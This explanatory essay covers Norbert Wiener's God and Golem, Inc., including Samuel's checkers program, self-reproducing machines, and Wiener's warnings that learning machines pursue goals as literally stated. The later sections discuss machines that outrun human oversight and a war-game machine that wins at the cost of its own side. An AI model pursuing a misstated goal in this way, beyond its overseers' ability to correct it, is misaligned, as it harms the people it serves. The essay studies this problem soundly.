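# Norbert Wiener's God and Golem, Inc. (1964): machines that learn, reproduce and grant wishes

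## How the book came about and what it says of machines that learn

*God and Golem, Inc.* (1964) is the last book by Norbert Wiener, an American mathematician who taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and founded cybernetics. He subtitled it *A Comment on Certain Points Where Cybernetics Impinges on Religion*.

Wiener, born in 1894, earned a doctorate at Harvard at eighteen and joined MIT in 1919. During the Second World War he worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns, which required predicting where a pilot would be when the shell arrived. That work contributed to *Cybernetics* (1948), his founding book on communication and control in machines and living things. One of its central ideas is feedback, which means comparing the result so far with the goal and correcting the action. A thermostat uses feedback to control a furnace, as a person does when reaching for a glass. In *The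 Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), Wiener applied the same ideas to society and ethics.

By the early 1960s Wiener thought enough had happened to justify another book. Engineers and biologists were using cybernetics as a working technique, and he wrote that unemployment from automation was "no longer conjectural". He tried out the material in lectures at Yale in January 1962 and at a seminar that summer at Royaumont, near Paris, then rewrote it completely. He signed the preface on 30 August 1963 and died in March 1964, shortly before the book came out. It won a National Book Award the following year.

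The book discusses machines that learn, machines that reproduce themselves, and the coordination of machine and man. Each theme involves something that people tend to reserve for living beings or for God. Wiener proposes to use "limited analogies" from engineering to clarify religious questions a little, without offering a theology. He admits that this does some violence to religion, as the anatomist's knife does to the body.

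In Jewish legend, the Golem of Prague is a clay figure that a rabbi shaped and brought to life. On the last page of the book, Wiener calls the machine the modern counterpart of the Golem because he has treated all creative activity, "from God to the machine", under one set of concepts, and the Golem is the creature that man makes. His reason for using the name is not that some versions of the legend make the Golem a servant who obeys too literally.

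### Samuel's checkers program

Wiener's only evidence that machines can learn is a program that improved at checkers (draughts in Britain). Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had worked on it in his spare time for some years. His paper *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) explains how it worked.

No computer could examine every line of play; Samuel put the number of choices at about 10^40. His program looked a few moves ahead, usually at least three and never more than twenty, and went deeper along a line when a capture was pending. It scored the positions at the ends of these lines and worked backward, choosing the highest-scoring branch on its own turns and assuming the opponent would choose the lowest-scoring branch on theirs. This gave the best next move if the opponent judged positions the same way.

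The program scored a position by measuring features such as mobility or control of the center, multiplying each by a weight and adding up the products. The most important feature was piece advantage, with a king worth one and a half ordinary pieces. Samuel set that term himself and did not let the program change it.

Samuel tried two methods of learning. In rote learning, the program stored positions it had met, along with the scores that look-ahead had given them. When a three-move search ended on a stored position whose score had also come from a three-move search, the program had in effect looked six moves ahead. Its tape held about 53,000 positions, and the program gradually discarded those that went unused. This version played good openings and recognized won and lost endings early, but its middle game hardly improved. Samuel rated it a better-than-average novice.

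The other method, learning by generalization, changed the weights. Samuel had the program play against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha revised its weights during a game, while Beta kept the same weights throughout. At each of its moves, Alpha subtracted the score it had given its previous position from the score that look-ahead gave the current one. Samuel called the difference delta. If the scores were 5 and then 9, delta was 4 and the earlier score had been too low, so features that had counted in Alpha's favor needed more weight and those that had counted against it needed less. Alpha adjusted the weights gradually, keeping a running correlation between each feature's contribution and the sign of delta and setting the weights from those correlations. It also replaced features that correlated poorly with others from a reserve list, using 16 out of 38 at a time.

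In a first series of 28 games, Alpha's play improved from extremely poor to "better-than-average", though Samuel found the learning erratic. He concluded that a program could learn to play better than its author in 8 or 10 hours of machine time, starting with the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features without their proper weights.

### What Wiener means by learning

Wiener defines learning broadly, without requiring the learner to be conscious or alive. A system turns incoming messages into outgoing ones according to a rule. It learns if there is a test of how well it performs and it adjusts the rule so that its performance on the test tends to improve.

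This kind of learning requires a clear test of success. A checkers player may not know how to win, but it is clear whether a finished game was won or lost. Wiener contrasts this with the croquet game in *Alice in Wonderland*, where the Queen keeps changing the rules, so winning means nothing and no one could learn a successful policy. He expected learning machines to follow wherever people could state an objective criterion of success, and he thought it likely that planners were already turning war and business into formal games with such criteria.

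Wiener's own illustration uses what he calls a figure of merit, the number a game-playing machine gives each possible move. He supposes that it combines three features, command of the board, mobility and number of pieces, and remarks that their respective weights might be 10:3:2 or 9:4:4. The choice of weights determines which of two invented moves scores higher. Move A rates 3 for command and 0 for the other two features, while move B rates 2 for command, 2 for mobility and 1 for number of pieces.

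| Weights | Move A (3, 0, 0) | Move B (2, 2, 1) | Machine plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:3:2 | 30 | 20 + 6 + 2 = 28 | A |
| 9:4:4 | 27 | 18 + 8 + 4 = 30 | B |

The board is the same in both rows. A machine with fixed weights will choose A every time, so an opponent who has found the answer to A can keep using it. Wiener compares this to chess by mail, where a player learns a distant opponent's character from the moves alone. A machine with fixed weights has a rigid character, but if the machine revises its weights, a trick that worked last week may fail.

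According to Wiener, the machine finds better weights by going back over the games it has played and favoring the weightings that went with wins. He had given the same account four years earlier in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), where the machine stops from time to time to assess which weighting corresponds best to won games. IBM's company history page *The games that helped AI evolve* still gives a version of this story.

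Samuel's program set its weights differently. It adjusted Alpha's weights during the game so that Alpha's evaluations agreed more closely with its own look-ahead. The result of a game mostly decided which set of weights survived. If Alpha won, Beta took over its weights. If Alpha received three black marks for losing or falling behind, the program cut its leading adjustable weight to zero to keep it from staying stuck. In 1988 Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, described Samuel's program as the earliest and best-known use of a temporal-difference method, which corrects an earlier prediction using a later one without waiting for the final outcome.

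The difference affects how quickly the program can learn and whether its learning improves its play. Samuel's games averaged 68 moves, of which about 20 led to a change in the scoring, whereas a win or a loss gives only one result for the whole game and doesn't show which move led to it. But a program that only has to make its own scores consistent can do so without playing well. Samuel pointed out in a footnote that it might settle on something that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board, and he used the fixed piece-advantage term to guard against this. So within a game the program was learning to predict a score built around having more pieces, which Samuel had chosen because it usually goes with winning. The program still fits Wiener's definition, since it did get better at checkers, but its learning was less closely tied to winning than his description suggests.

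### The dispute in *Science*

Wiener's 1960 article, adapted from a lecture he gave in Chicago in December 1959, began by attacking the popular assumption that nothing can come out of a machine that its makers have not put in. People found this assumption comforting because it implied that humans could interfere with the machine at any time. Wiener answered that "machines can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". After 10 to 20 hours of play, the checkers program beat the man who programmed it, and people who had played it told Wiener that it showed originality in its tactics and even in the weighting of its strategy.

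Wiener also argued that even if people can in principle understand any machine they build, they may need longer to understand it than the machine needs to finish its job. Their criticism would then come too late to be useful. A driver who notices a wall only after hitting it has the same problem. Control depends on feedback, so the power to stop a machine doesn't help someone who doesn't know it needs stopping. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, a disease in which patients have sound muscles but cannot stand because they receive no information from their limbs about their position.

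Samuel replied in *Science* that September. In the passages reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he says that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from these by the programmer's rules. He argues that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and human action is as mechanical as the machine's. Two years later, in *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

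The two men were partly answering different questions. One was whether a machine can find something its maker did not foresee, the other was whether the machine's aims remain its maker's, and a person can answer yes to both.

Wiener had the better case on unforeseen results, but the argument he gives in the book is flawed. He argues that if Samuel had foreseen all the machine's new habits, he would have had no difficulty beating it. But a program with fixed weights, all chosen by its author, can beat the author simply by examining more positions. Samuel's own records are better evidence. At least 20 different features held the largest weight at some time during the first 28 games, and two of them returned to the top with their signs reversed, so that what had counted for a position now counted against it. Samuel had supplied the list of features and the procedure, but not those weights. He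 could fairly have added that the list was all his, and that he had found no satisfactory way for the program to invent features of its own.

Later programs made it harder to claim that nothing new comes out of a machine. In October 1996 EQP, a theorem-proving program that William McCune wrote at Argonne National Laboratory, proved the Robbins conjecture, which says that three particular equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of logic. The problem dated from the 1930s, and Alfred Tarski, a leading logician, had worked on it without success. EQP's successful search took about eight days. No one had put the proof into the machine, since no one had found one before. Every theorem a person proves is implicit in the axioms, so if Samuel's sentence means only that EQP's proof was implicit in its axioms and program, it no longer distinguishes machines from mathematicians.

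Samuel had a stronger case about aims, at least for the machine he had built. He reports that reversing the sign of the piece-advantage term makes the program play "give-away" checkers, where the object is to lose one's pieces, and that the program gets better at this as it learns. This is good evidence about programs whose learning cannot change the aim their maker wrote, but little evidence about machines built otherwise. Wiener doubted that machines would keep serving the aims they were given as they improved. People want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, he wrote, and "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". His argument relies on an analogy with human slaves, who had purposes of their own before anyone enslaved them, and Samuel's denial that machines have a will directly challenges that analogy. Two of Wiener's other arguments do not require a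 machine to have a will. He worried that people would give a machine a purpose slightly different from their own, as in the old tales of granted wishes. He also argued that a machine can outpace its supervisors while doing nothing except following their rules.

### Can a creator lose to a creature?

Samuel's defeats interested Wiener because Samuel had made the opponent that beat him. In the Book of Job and Milton's *Paradise Lost*, the Devil plays a game with God, for one man's soul or for everybody's. Orthodox Jewish and Christian belief makes the Devil one of God's creatures, since otherwise the universe would have two independent powers, as the Manicheans held. So Wiener asks whether a creator can play a significant game against something that owes all its powers to him. If God is strictly omnipotent and omniscient, it seems not, because the Devil would be foolish to play and the outcome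 of the war in heaven would be certain. Wiener prefers to treat the conflict as real, so he accepts that God is less than absolutely omnipotent and may lose.

Wiener had prepared for this in the opening chapter, where he calls "omnipotence" a loose way of asserting very great power. He says the old riddle about whether God can make a stone too heavy for Him to lift goes wrong in the same way as dividing infinity by infinity. If a creator's power need only be very great, not unlimited, the inventor of a game-playing machine is a creator on a small scale, and Samuel's losses show that the machine can be a real opponent for its creator.

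This is true of inventors, but as theology it will persuade only readers already willing to give up the idea that God is omnipotent. Others can reply that in the Book of Job itself, Satan may do to Job only what God permits.

### The forecast about chess

Wiener thought that the checkers program, with a little more work on its endings, "may begin to approach master level", but it was much further from that level than he supposed. In 1962 it won a much-publicized game against Robert Nealey, whom IBM billed as a former Connecticut champion. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, Nealey had not yet won that title, and both sides blundered. Nealey won the rematch with one win and five draws. In 1966 the program played four games against each of the two contenders for the world championship and lost all eight. The first machine to win the title, in 1994, was Chinook,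 a program from the University of Alberta, whose makers announced in April 2007 that they had solved checkers. Checkers is now, like ticktacktoe, a game whose best line of play is known, the kind Wiener called uninteresting.

He was more careful about chess. He passed on a forecast by friends that machines would reach master strength in 10 to 25 years, but in 1960 he said he would not make one himself because he was not a chess expert. Counted from the Chicago lecture, the forecast means between the end of 1969 and the end of 1984; counted from the book's preface, it means between 1973 and 1988. Belle, a chess computer from Bell Laboratories, earned the United States Chess Federation's master title in 1983, late in both periods. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

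In the book, Wiener's friends also wrongly predict that chess will soon stop being an interesting human occupation. They reasoned that a game loses its interest once machines have mastered it. But two people at a board do not have the machine's calculations in their heads, so their game is as open as it was before, and afterward each can use a computer to find where it turned. In December 2022, 25 years after Kasparov's defeat, Chess.com passed 100 million members.

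## How one machine could copy another

Samuel's program learned from its own games. Wiener thought that a species also learns, through natural selection, and that it can do so only because living things produce offspring like themselves. In chapters III and IV he therefore asks whether a machine can make another machine in its own image, as Genesis says God made man. He answers yes and gives an existence proof, which describes one method that would work. He did not think it was the only method, and he was certain that living things do not use it.

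Wiener left out the mathematics and warned readers that even his paraphrase would be "rough going". He gave a fuller sketch in a chapter added to the second edition of *Cybernetics* (Wiener, 1961), where he referred specialists to his lectures, *Nonlinear Problems in Random Theory*. Amar Bose had already worked through the theory step by step in his MIT doctoral research, published as *A Theory of Nonlinear Systems* (Bose, 1956).

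### What counts as a copy

To explain how one machine could copy another, Wiener defines a machine as a transducer, a device that turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, as a simple amplifier does. Its output at any moment depends on the inputs it has received up to then. The definition leaves out what the machine is made of and where it gets its energy.

Wiener then distinguishes pictorial images, which look like their originals, from operative images, which do what their originals do. Pygmalion's statue was a pictorial image of the woman he wanted until the gods brought it to life and made it an operative one. A lathe can copy a gunstock well enough for use because a gunstock needs little more than the right shape. A circuit has a more complicated job, but an image of one printed in metallic ink can work as the circuit itself. An operative image need not look like its original. An operative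 copy of a machine must give the same output as the original for every possible input.

### Why Wiener tests with noise

Engineers already had a way to do this for linear circuits, in which the response to two inputs added together is the sum of the responses to each. If a sine wave goes into such a circuit, a sine wave of the same frequency comes out, changed only in size and timing. Since a signal can be broken down into sine waves, an engineer who measures the response at every frequency can predict the response to any signal.

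Testing a circuit one frequency at a time fails if the circuit is nonlinear. In a circuit that squares its input, for example, a sine wave of frequency f produces a steady voltage plus a wave of frequency 2f. Two sine waves together, of frequencies f and g, also produce waves at f + g and f − g, which an engineer would miss by testing each frequency separately. Rectifiers and voltage limiters are nonlinear, and Wiener adds that, strictly speaking, every real circuit is.

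Wiener replaces the sine wave with shot noise, which he calls the shot effect. An electric current consists of separate electrons arriving at random, so it fluctuates slightly. Engineers usually consider this noise a nuisance, but manufacturers sold generators that produced it on purpose. Over a long enough time, shot noise will come close to any signal of finite length. Two machines that always respond alike to the noise will therefore respond alike to any input. The noise also carries as little information as an input can, so any pattern in the output must come mainly from the machine.

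Nobody could wait for the noise to imitate every signal of interest. Wiener's method gets around this by measuring averages.

### The white boxes

Wiener calls the machine to be copied a black box, because its inner structure is unknown. He compares it with a standard set of white boxes, whose structure is known, and works out how much of each he must combine to reproduce the black box.

The white boxes first have to reduce the input's whole past to a list of numbers called Laguerre coefficients, u₁, u₂ and so on. Each is a weighted sum of past inputs. In u₁, an input from t units of time ago has the weight e^(−t/2). In u₂, its weight is (1 − t)e^(−t/2), and later coefficients use weighting curves that change sign more often. Bose describes a ladder of ordinary electrical components that produces these numbers continuously as voltages. When the input is shot noise, the voltages vary independently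 and each follows a bell curve. The engineer can adjust the noise so that each voltage has a variance of 1.

The nonlinear part comes next. Each white box applies Hermite polynomials to these numbers and multiplies the results. The first few Hermite polynomials are u, u² − 1 and u³ − 3u, so one white box might give u₁(u₂² − 1)/√2. Wiener needs the set to have three properties:

- It is closed, meaning that combinations of white boxes can approximate any machine of the kind he considers as closely as one likes.
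- It is normal: under noise of unit strength, the square of each box's output averages 1.
- It is orthogonal: under the same noise, the product of the outputs of two different boxes averages zero.

If the black box's output is c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + c₃w₃ and so on, where the w's are the outputs of the white boxes, then multiplying it by w₂ and averaging gives c₂. Orthogonality makes the other terms average to zero, and normality makes the average of w₂² equal 1. An engineer can therefore find each coefficient by feeding the same noise to the black box and the corresponding white box, multiplying their outputs and averaging.

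In principle, the average is over all possible stretches of noise. By the ergodic theorem, the engineer can instead average a single run over time and get the right answer with probability 1. A resistor and a capacitor can do the averaging.

A black box without memory, whose output depends only on the present input x, illustrates the arithmetic. The input is noise with a bell-curve distribution, mean 0 and variance 1. The box computes y = 2x + 3(x² − 1), but the engineer does not know this formula. For such noise, x², x³ and x⁴ average 1, 0 and 3, so (x² − 1)² = x⁴ − 2x² + 1 averages 3 − 2 + 1 = 2.

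| White box | Average of its output times y | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| x | 2 × 1 + 3 × 0 | 2 |
| (x² − 1)/√2 | (2 × 0 + 3 × 2)/√2 | 3√2, about 4.243 |

Adding the white boxes in these proportions gives 2x + 3√2(x² − 1)/√2, which is exactly y. The next white box, (x³ − 3x)/√6, would have a coefficient of zero.

Wiener removes the need for a person to read the meters by having each reading set a potentiometer, a dial that controls how much of a white box's output enters the sum. In *Cybernetics* he says feedback can make all the white boxes adjust themselves at once. The black box then transfers its way of acting to a blank machine "by its own operation".

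### The cost and the limits

With memory, the number of white boxes grows quickly. If ten Laguerre coefficients describe the past and the engineer keeps terms up to third order, there are 286 coefficients to measure: 1 constant, 10 first-order, 55 second-order and 220 third-order. If each of the ten can independently appear at any order from zero to three, there are 4¹⁰, or more than a million. Bose named the many multiplying circuits as the main obstacle and judged the theory "of greater theoretical than practical interest". In the book, Wiener separates the question of expense from that of possibility, which is fair for an existence proof.

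The restrictions on the kind of machine are more serious. Bose says that the machine's behavior must not change with time and that the influence of past inputs must fade. A switch that flips at every pulse does not qualify, because its present position depends on every pulse it has ever received. Samuel's checkers program does not qualify either, because it can stand idle for a year and still have the weights it learned. Wiener's method of reproduction therefore would not copy the machine he gives as his example of learning.

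A copy with a limited number of terms also matches the original best on inputs that resemble the noise. If a circuit cuts off signals ten times larger than the noise usually gets, the test will almost certainly not reveal the cutoff, and the copy will give the wrong output for the first signal that large.

### A machine sent as a message

Anyone who has the coefficients can copy the machine without the original. In the case above, a clerk could telegraph the numbers 2 and 4.243, and a recipient with a blank set of white boxes could set the dials to those values. "Thus the machine may generate the message," Wiener writes, and the message may generate another machine. He compares this to the old joke that a hen is merely an egg's way of making another egg.

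Wiener had also considered the idea that a human being could travel by telegraph. He thought it might remain impracticable for as long as the human race exists, but not that it was inconceivable. His own method could not do it, however many terms it used, because it requires old inputs to lose their influence, and people remember their childhoods. Even if a better method succeeded, it would produce an operative image, something that acts as the traveler would. Wiener doesn't discuss whether the image would be the traveler.

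### Heredity and variation, but no selection

Wiener distinguishes individual learning, which happens within one life, from species learning, which happens over many generations. His example in *Cybernetics* is birds, which build nests and court correctly the first time with little instruction because most of the learning happened earlier, in the species. Humans depend far more on individual learning, and Wiener suggests that much of what the human species has learned is how to produce individuals who learn well.

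Darwin's theory, as Wiener summarizes it, requires offspring to resemble their parents, to differ from them in ways that can be inherited, and to differ in how likely they are to survive. He finds the first two in his machines. Copies vary because no engineer can set a dial perfectly. Suppose the second dial is set to 4.1 instead of 4.243. The copy then computes about 2x + 2.9(x² − 1). If this copy serves as the next original, the test will measure 4.1, and the next copy will have the same error plus any new one. The first copy resembles the black box only in what it does, but later copies also match their originals in structure, because one set of white boxes is being copied onto another.

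Nothing in the scheme makes one variant leave more copies than another, so copying errors accumulate at random and the species learns nothing. Samuel's program came closer to selection, because it copied a set of weights only after that set had won a game. Wiener could have used this to connect learning and reproduction, but he didn't.

### The biochemists' objection

When Wiener presented the scheme to philosophers and biochemists, they told him that the two processes were entirely different. A machine consists of iron and brass, whose fine chemical structure has nothing to do with their job, whereas living matter is organized down to its molecules. It also multiplies by a template process: the two strands of a double spiral separate, and each gathers the pieces it needs to rebuild the other. (Wiener's version of the objection runs this together with the making of proteins, and he describes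 the double chain as one of amino acids. The double spiral is DNA, which contains none.)

Wiener accepted that the details differ. He replied that living things are probably not alive below the level of molecules either, and that in the newer solid-state devices the fine structure of the material does matter. He also thought it as risky to reject an analogy without proof as to assert one on too little evidence, and he suspected that people disliked this one for the same reasons they had once condemned sorcery. In his view, both processes involve something with a definite form causing material that could take many forms to take that one. This is true, but the likeness is too general for anyone to infer how genes work from how white boxes work.

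Wiener said that a template alone could not explain how a gene is copied, since something must also bring the gene and its raw materials together. He suggested that radiation might do this. In *Cybernetics* he had guessed that a virus might emit infrared waves whose frequencies helped the surrounding material form more of the same virus. To test the idea, he proposed measuring which frequencies a mass of tobacco mosaic virus absorbs and emits, then shining light of those frequencies on virus in a nutrient to see whether it affects the production of more virus. He admitted that he had not worked out the details.

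The account that biologists now accept does not include the guess. The building blocks of DNA reach an exposed strand by random motion, the ones that fit form weak chemical bonds with it, and an enzyme joins them into a chain. Wiener was right that a template needs some physical process to make it work, but that process is ordinary chemistry.

### Von Neumann's automaton

A stronger objection is that somebody must build the blank machine before Wiener's black box can reproduce. This requires a complete set of white boxes, along with the noise generator, the multipliers and the averaging circuits. The original contributes only the positions of the dials, so the scheme copies behavior but does not build the new machine. The structures match from the second copy onward only because the builder has supplied another blank of the same design.

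By 1948, the Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann had worked on how a machine could build another. His automaton is surrounded by simple parts, from which it assembles a new automaton. It has a building unit, a copying unit and a control unit, and it carries a tape that describes all three. The control unit first has the copying unit duplicate the tape. It then has the building unit follow one tape to assemble the new automaton and attach the other tape to it. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of early self-reproducing machines, explains that copying the tape as well as following it avoids an infinite regress. If the automaton could only follow the tape, the tape would have to describe itself, including that description, and so on without end. Cells also both copy DNA and follow it as instructions, although von Neumann proposed his scheme before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

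Von Neumann also had to assume some ready-made parts, and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg suggested that the automaton's surroundings might beg the question. Von Neumann replied in a letter that the surroundings are the same for every automaton, so they cannot contain the information that specifies a particular one. Wiener could defend his dial settings in the same way, since one blank design serves for every black box, but the argument does not cover the blank itself. Von Neumann warned that by choosing parts that are too large "you lose the problem at the moment of defining it", and a blank that needs only its dials set is a very large part.

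The two schemes also differ in what their errors can lead to. According to *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, von Neumann thought self-copying alone was trivial, since crystals do it, and wanted to know how complex a machine must be to evolve by natural selection. A random change to the part of the tape that describes the copying machinery usually leaves the offspring sterile. But the tape can also describe an extra device that does some other job, and a change to that description passes to later generations without stopping reproduction, so the device can become more complicated over time. Wiener's machines can vary only in the settings of the white boxes they start with.

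Wiener wrote that von Neumann had settled whether a machine could be complicated enough to reproduce, and that he himself was concerned with a practical procedure. Yet von Neumann's design also remained on paper for decades. It was unfinished when he died in 1957, and it did not account for fuel or repair. In the version he worked out in most detail, one automaton and its tape occupy about 200,000 squares of a grid. Pesavento (1995) presented the first working computer version, somewhat simplified, in *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*. *From Idea to Reality* rates cybernetics' contributions to the subject in this period as far less substantial and influential than von Neumann's.

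### What became of the method

Engineers kept Wiener's method for analyzing a machine but had little use for the part that reproduces one. Bose noticed that the measurements don't require the black box to be present, or even to exist. If an engineer has recordings of the noise and the desired output, the same averages give the best available approximation to a filter that turns the noise into that output. This works only when the input is shot noise, so Bose devised a different set of functions for other inputs.

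MIT researchers later reported in *Statistical Communication Theory*, a progress report written after mid-1964, that a related form of the analysis was useful for a wide class of nonlinear systems. This form describes a system by kernels, which show how the output depends on the input at one past moment, on the inputs at two past moments together, and so on.

Engineers were still working with Wiener's model three decades later. Hashad, at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, adapted the theory to data recorded at separate moments, using a discrete version of the Laguerre functions (*Analysis of Non-Gaussian Processes Using the Wiener Model of Discrete Nonlinear Systems*, 1994).

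## Machines that give what was asked and not what was wanted

After discussing what machines can do, Wiener turns in chapter V to what people want them for. Two hundred years earlier, he writes, a scholar who claimed to make machines that learned games or reproduced themselves would have ended up before the Inquisition, unless he could persuade a great patron that he could also make gold. Wiener asks why the Church condemned sorcery and whether any of its reasons still apply.

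Wiener's example of sorcery is the Black Mass. The sorcerer shares the orthodox belief that a priest turns bread into the body of Christ, and that the bread can then work further miracles, but he wants those miracles for himself. The power is good, and the sin lies in diverting it from the glory of God. Simony, the buying and selling of church offices and the powers that go with them, is named after Simon Magus, who tried to buy miraculous powers from Saint Peter. Wiener applies the terms sorcery and simony to the use of automation for personal profit or nuclear war, and thinks that people who don't believe in God can still recognize the sin. Taken literally, this would make anyone who automates a factory for profit a sorcerer. His other phrase, "the use of great powers for base purposes", is easier to defend. He exempts people who study automata and how to make them out of curiosity.

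The modern sorcerer is the "gadget worshiper", an engineer or manager who admires machines because people are undependable. Wiener knew the type best from American business but thought it existed under communism too. He chooses meek, hardworking subordinates who are useless once he stops directing them. A machine suits him even better because it never answers back or gives him a questioning glance when he does something shady.

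Wiener suspects that the gadget worshiper also wants to shift responsibility for a terrible decision to a machine that looks objective and that nobody fully understands, though he admits that this motive is hard to prove in any particular case. He compares it to shipwrecked sailors drawing lots to decide whom to eat, to the use of blanks in some of a firing squad's rifles, and to the plea of Adolf Eichmann, who organized the deportation of Jews to Nazi death camps, that he had followed orders. Wiener expects whoever starts the next atomic war to ease his conscience in the same way.

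A subordinate who never questions an order won't ask about its purpose. But an ordinary employee told to raise some money quickly will not kill the employer's son to get it, even if the employer never rules that out.

### Three tales

Wiener takes his warnings from stories about magic. In the *Arabian Nights*, a fisherman opens a sealed jar and frees a jinni, a spirit whom King Solomon had imprisoned. The jinni at first meant to reward his rescuer, but over the ages he decided to kill him instead. The fisherman asks how someone so large fitted into so small a jar, and when the jinni climbs back in to show him, the fisherman shuts the lid. In Goethe's poem *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, a lazy boy enchants a broom to fetch water for him and then can't remember the words that stop it. He has nearly drowned by the time the sorcerer comes home.

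The last story is W. W. Jacobs's *The Monkey's Paw*. A sergeant-major back from India shows an English family a dried paw that grants three wishes to each of three owners. The father wishes for £200. Soon a man from the son's factory arrives to say that the son has died in an accident there and that the company admits no liability but offers £200 in sympathy. The parents wish for their son to come back. When something knocks at the door in the dark, they use the third wish to send it away.

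In his 1960 article, Wiener cited all three as tales of literal-minded magic, but only Jacobs's story clearly fits. The fisherman makes no wish, and the jinni is an enemy. The broom does what the boy wanted until the tub is full, and he would have been safe if he had known how to stop it. The paw delivers exactly £200, but in a way the father would have forbidden if he had thought of it. Even in that story, a holy man enchanted the paw to show the folly of defying fate, whereas a machine could do the same harm without malice if its instructions gave no weight to the son's life.

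Wiener concludes that magic grants "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for", and he expects automation to be just as literal, especially when the machines learn. A machine set to win will take no account of anything that the definition of winning leaves out. Learning adds to the danger because a learning machine finds moves that its designer did not foresee and so could not forbid. Samuel's view that a machine's intentions are only its programmer's does not remove this danger, since the machine does harm by carrying out exactly the intention that the programmer wrote down.

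### Winning a nuclear war on points

Wiener applies this to nuclear war. The rules of war games have always lagged behind real fighting, though when wars were frequent there were veterans who knew how the two differed. Nobody had fought a war in which both sides used atomic weapons. As Wiener had noted in 1960, humanity would probably be wiped out before a machine could get enough experience of such a war to learn from it. A machine that learned when to launch would therefore have to learn from an invented game, and somebody would have to define victory in it. Unless that definition included the survival of its own side, the machine would pursue victory even if it meant that side's extermination.

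Wiener gives no figures, so the ones in this example are invented. Suppose policy X destroys 90% of the enemy's forces and leaves the machine's own country a 10% chance of survival, while policy Y destroys 60% and leaves a 95% chance. The machine multiplies the chance of survival by a weight, adds the share of enemy forces destroyed, and chooses the policy with the higher total.

| Weight on survival | Policy X | Policy Y | Machine plays |
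|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.60 | X |
| 0.2 | 0.90 + 0.02 = 0.92 | 0.60 + 0.19 = 0.79 | X |
| 0.5 | 0.90 + 0.05 = 0.95 | 0.60 + 0.475 = 1.075 | Y |

Leaving survival out of the definition is the same as giving it a weight of zero. The machine chooses Y once the weight exceeds 0.30/0.85, or about 0.35. With a weight of 0.2, the definition of victory includes survival, but the machine still chooses the policy that will probably destroy its own country. So besides including survival in the definition, as Wiener suggests, the planners must either give it enough weight or reject any policy with less than, say, a 90% chance of survival.

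The result also depends on the planners' estimates. If they believed that X left an 80% chance of survival, Y would win only with a weight above 2. Wiener explains why they might believe this. Those who predict the least damage can pose as patriots. If nuclear war makes no sense, generals and admirals lose much of their purpose, and missile companies lose an ideal market, since each missile can be used only once. Wiener says that many such people, when they write the rules, will "forget to mention that the son should survive".

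Wiener had no evidence that the United States or the Soviet Union meant to let a learning machine choose the moment of attack, and said only that he knew of nothing to contradict the assumption. But his reasoning about victory applies to any contest that people score.

### Why the danger grows

People usually work toward their goals by feedback and can turn back when something looks wrong, so a badly stated goal does little harm. A machine with feedback also corrects its course, but only toward the goal as stated. Wiener thinks catastrophe becomes much more likely when the feedback is inside a machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished.

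Speed makes this worse because, as Wiener argued in 1960, people may not understand what a fast machine is doing until it has done it. But finding out too late can ruin someone even when the machine isn't especially fast. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt with a warehouse of unsalable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

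In the same article, Wiener wrote that if people use a machine whose action is too fast and irrevocable for them to interrupt, they must make certain beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire", rather than a "colorful imitation" of it. Later writers on AI risk took up this sentence. Wiener presented the problem as one of communication. When two agencies foreign to each other work together, and one has told the other only part of the purpose, the results will be unsatisfactory.

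Wiener's 1960 warning applied to machines that people cannot interrupt, but the book drops this condition. Wiener writes that a goal-seeking machine will not necessarily seek human goals unless people design it to. He adds that the designers must "foresee all steps of the process", whereas people acting for themselves can look a little way ahead and deal with new difficulties as they come.

Many people at the time put their hopes in fail-safe devices, which make a machine break down harmlessly, so that a pump empties itself rather than explodes. Wiener approved of them for a particular danger that engineers understand. They are of little use against a danger that nobody has recognized, and he thought that a remote threat to the whole human race might be discovered only through a careful study of society. He could have added that fail-safe devices work when a machine fails, and neither the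 bottle factory nor the machine that wins the war game fails.

Wiener's last reason is that people used to be too weak to carry out their badly stated purposes in full. When hunger and infant death were the main threats, it was safe to tell people to grow more food and have more children. He compares this weakness to gravity, which people see as a burden until they travel in space and need handles to hold on to.

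He had also dined with a group of doctors, one of them a Nobel laureate, who talked of someday curing old age. The idea terrified him. Doctors can safely aim to prolong life as long as everyone eventually dies. If they could postpone death indefinitely, the world could not support everyone they saved, almost every death would be some doctor's decision, and patients would see their doctor as a possible executioner. Whether or not medicine ever gets that far, the example shows how a good purpose can become a bad guide when people gain much more power to pursue it.

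### Handles, critics and new goals

Wiener doesn't want people to give up automation. He says he would hate to ride in the first automobile steered by photoelectric devices unless it had a handle that let him take over when it headed for a tree. Unlike a fail-safe device, the handle works even if the designer didn't foresee the danger. But the passenger has to see the tree in time, so a similar override would be little help against a missile launch.

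In chapter VI, Wiener asked which jobs should go to people and which to machines. Machines are faster and more uniform, but he thought the brain was far better at handling vague ideas. He estimated that a computer equivalent to a brain would fill a sphere about thirty feet across even if engineers could pack transistors as closely as neurons, which they could not.

One good combination of person and machine is an artificial hand that Wiener worked on. Electrodes pick up signals from the muscles left in the forearm, and these control motors that move the fingers. Wiener proposes adding pressure gauges to the fingertips. The gauges would work vibrators on the skin of the stump, so that the wearer could learn to feel with the hand and the feedback would again pass through a person.

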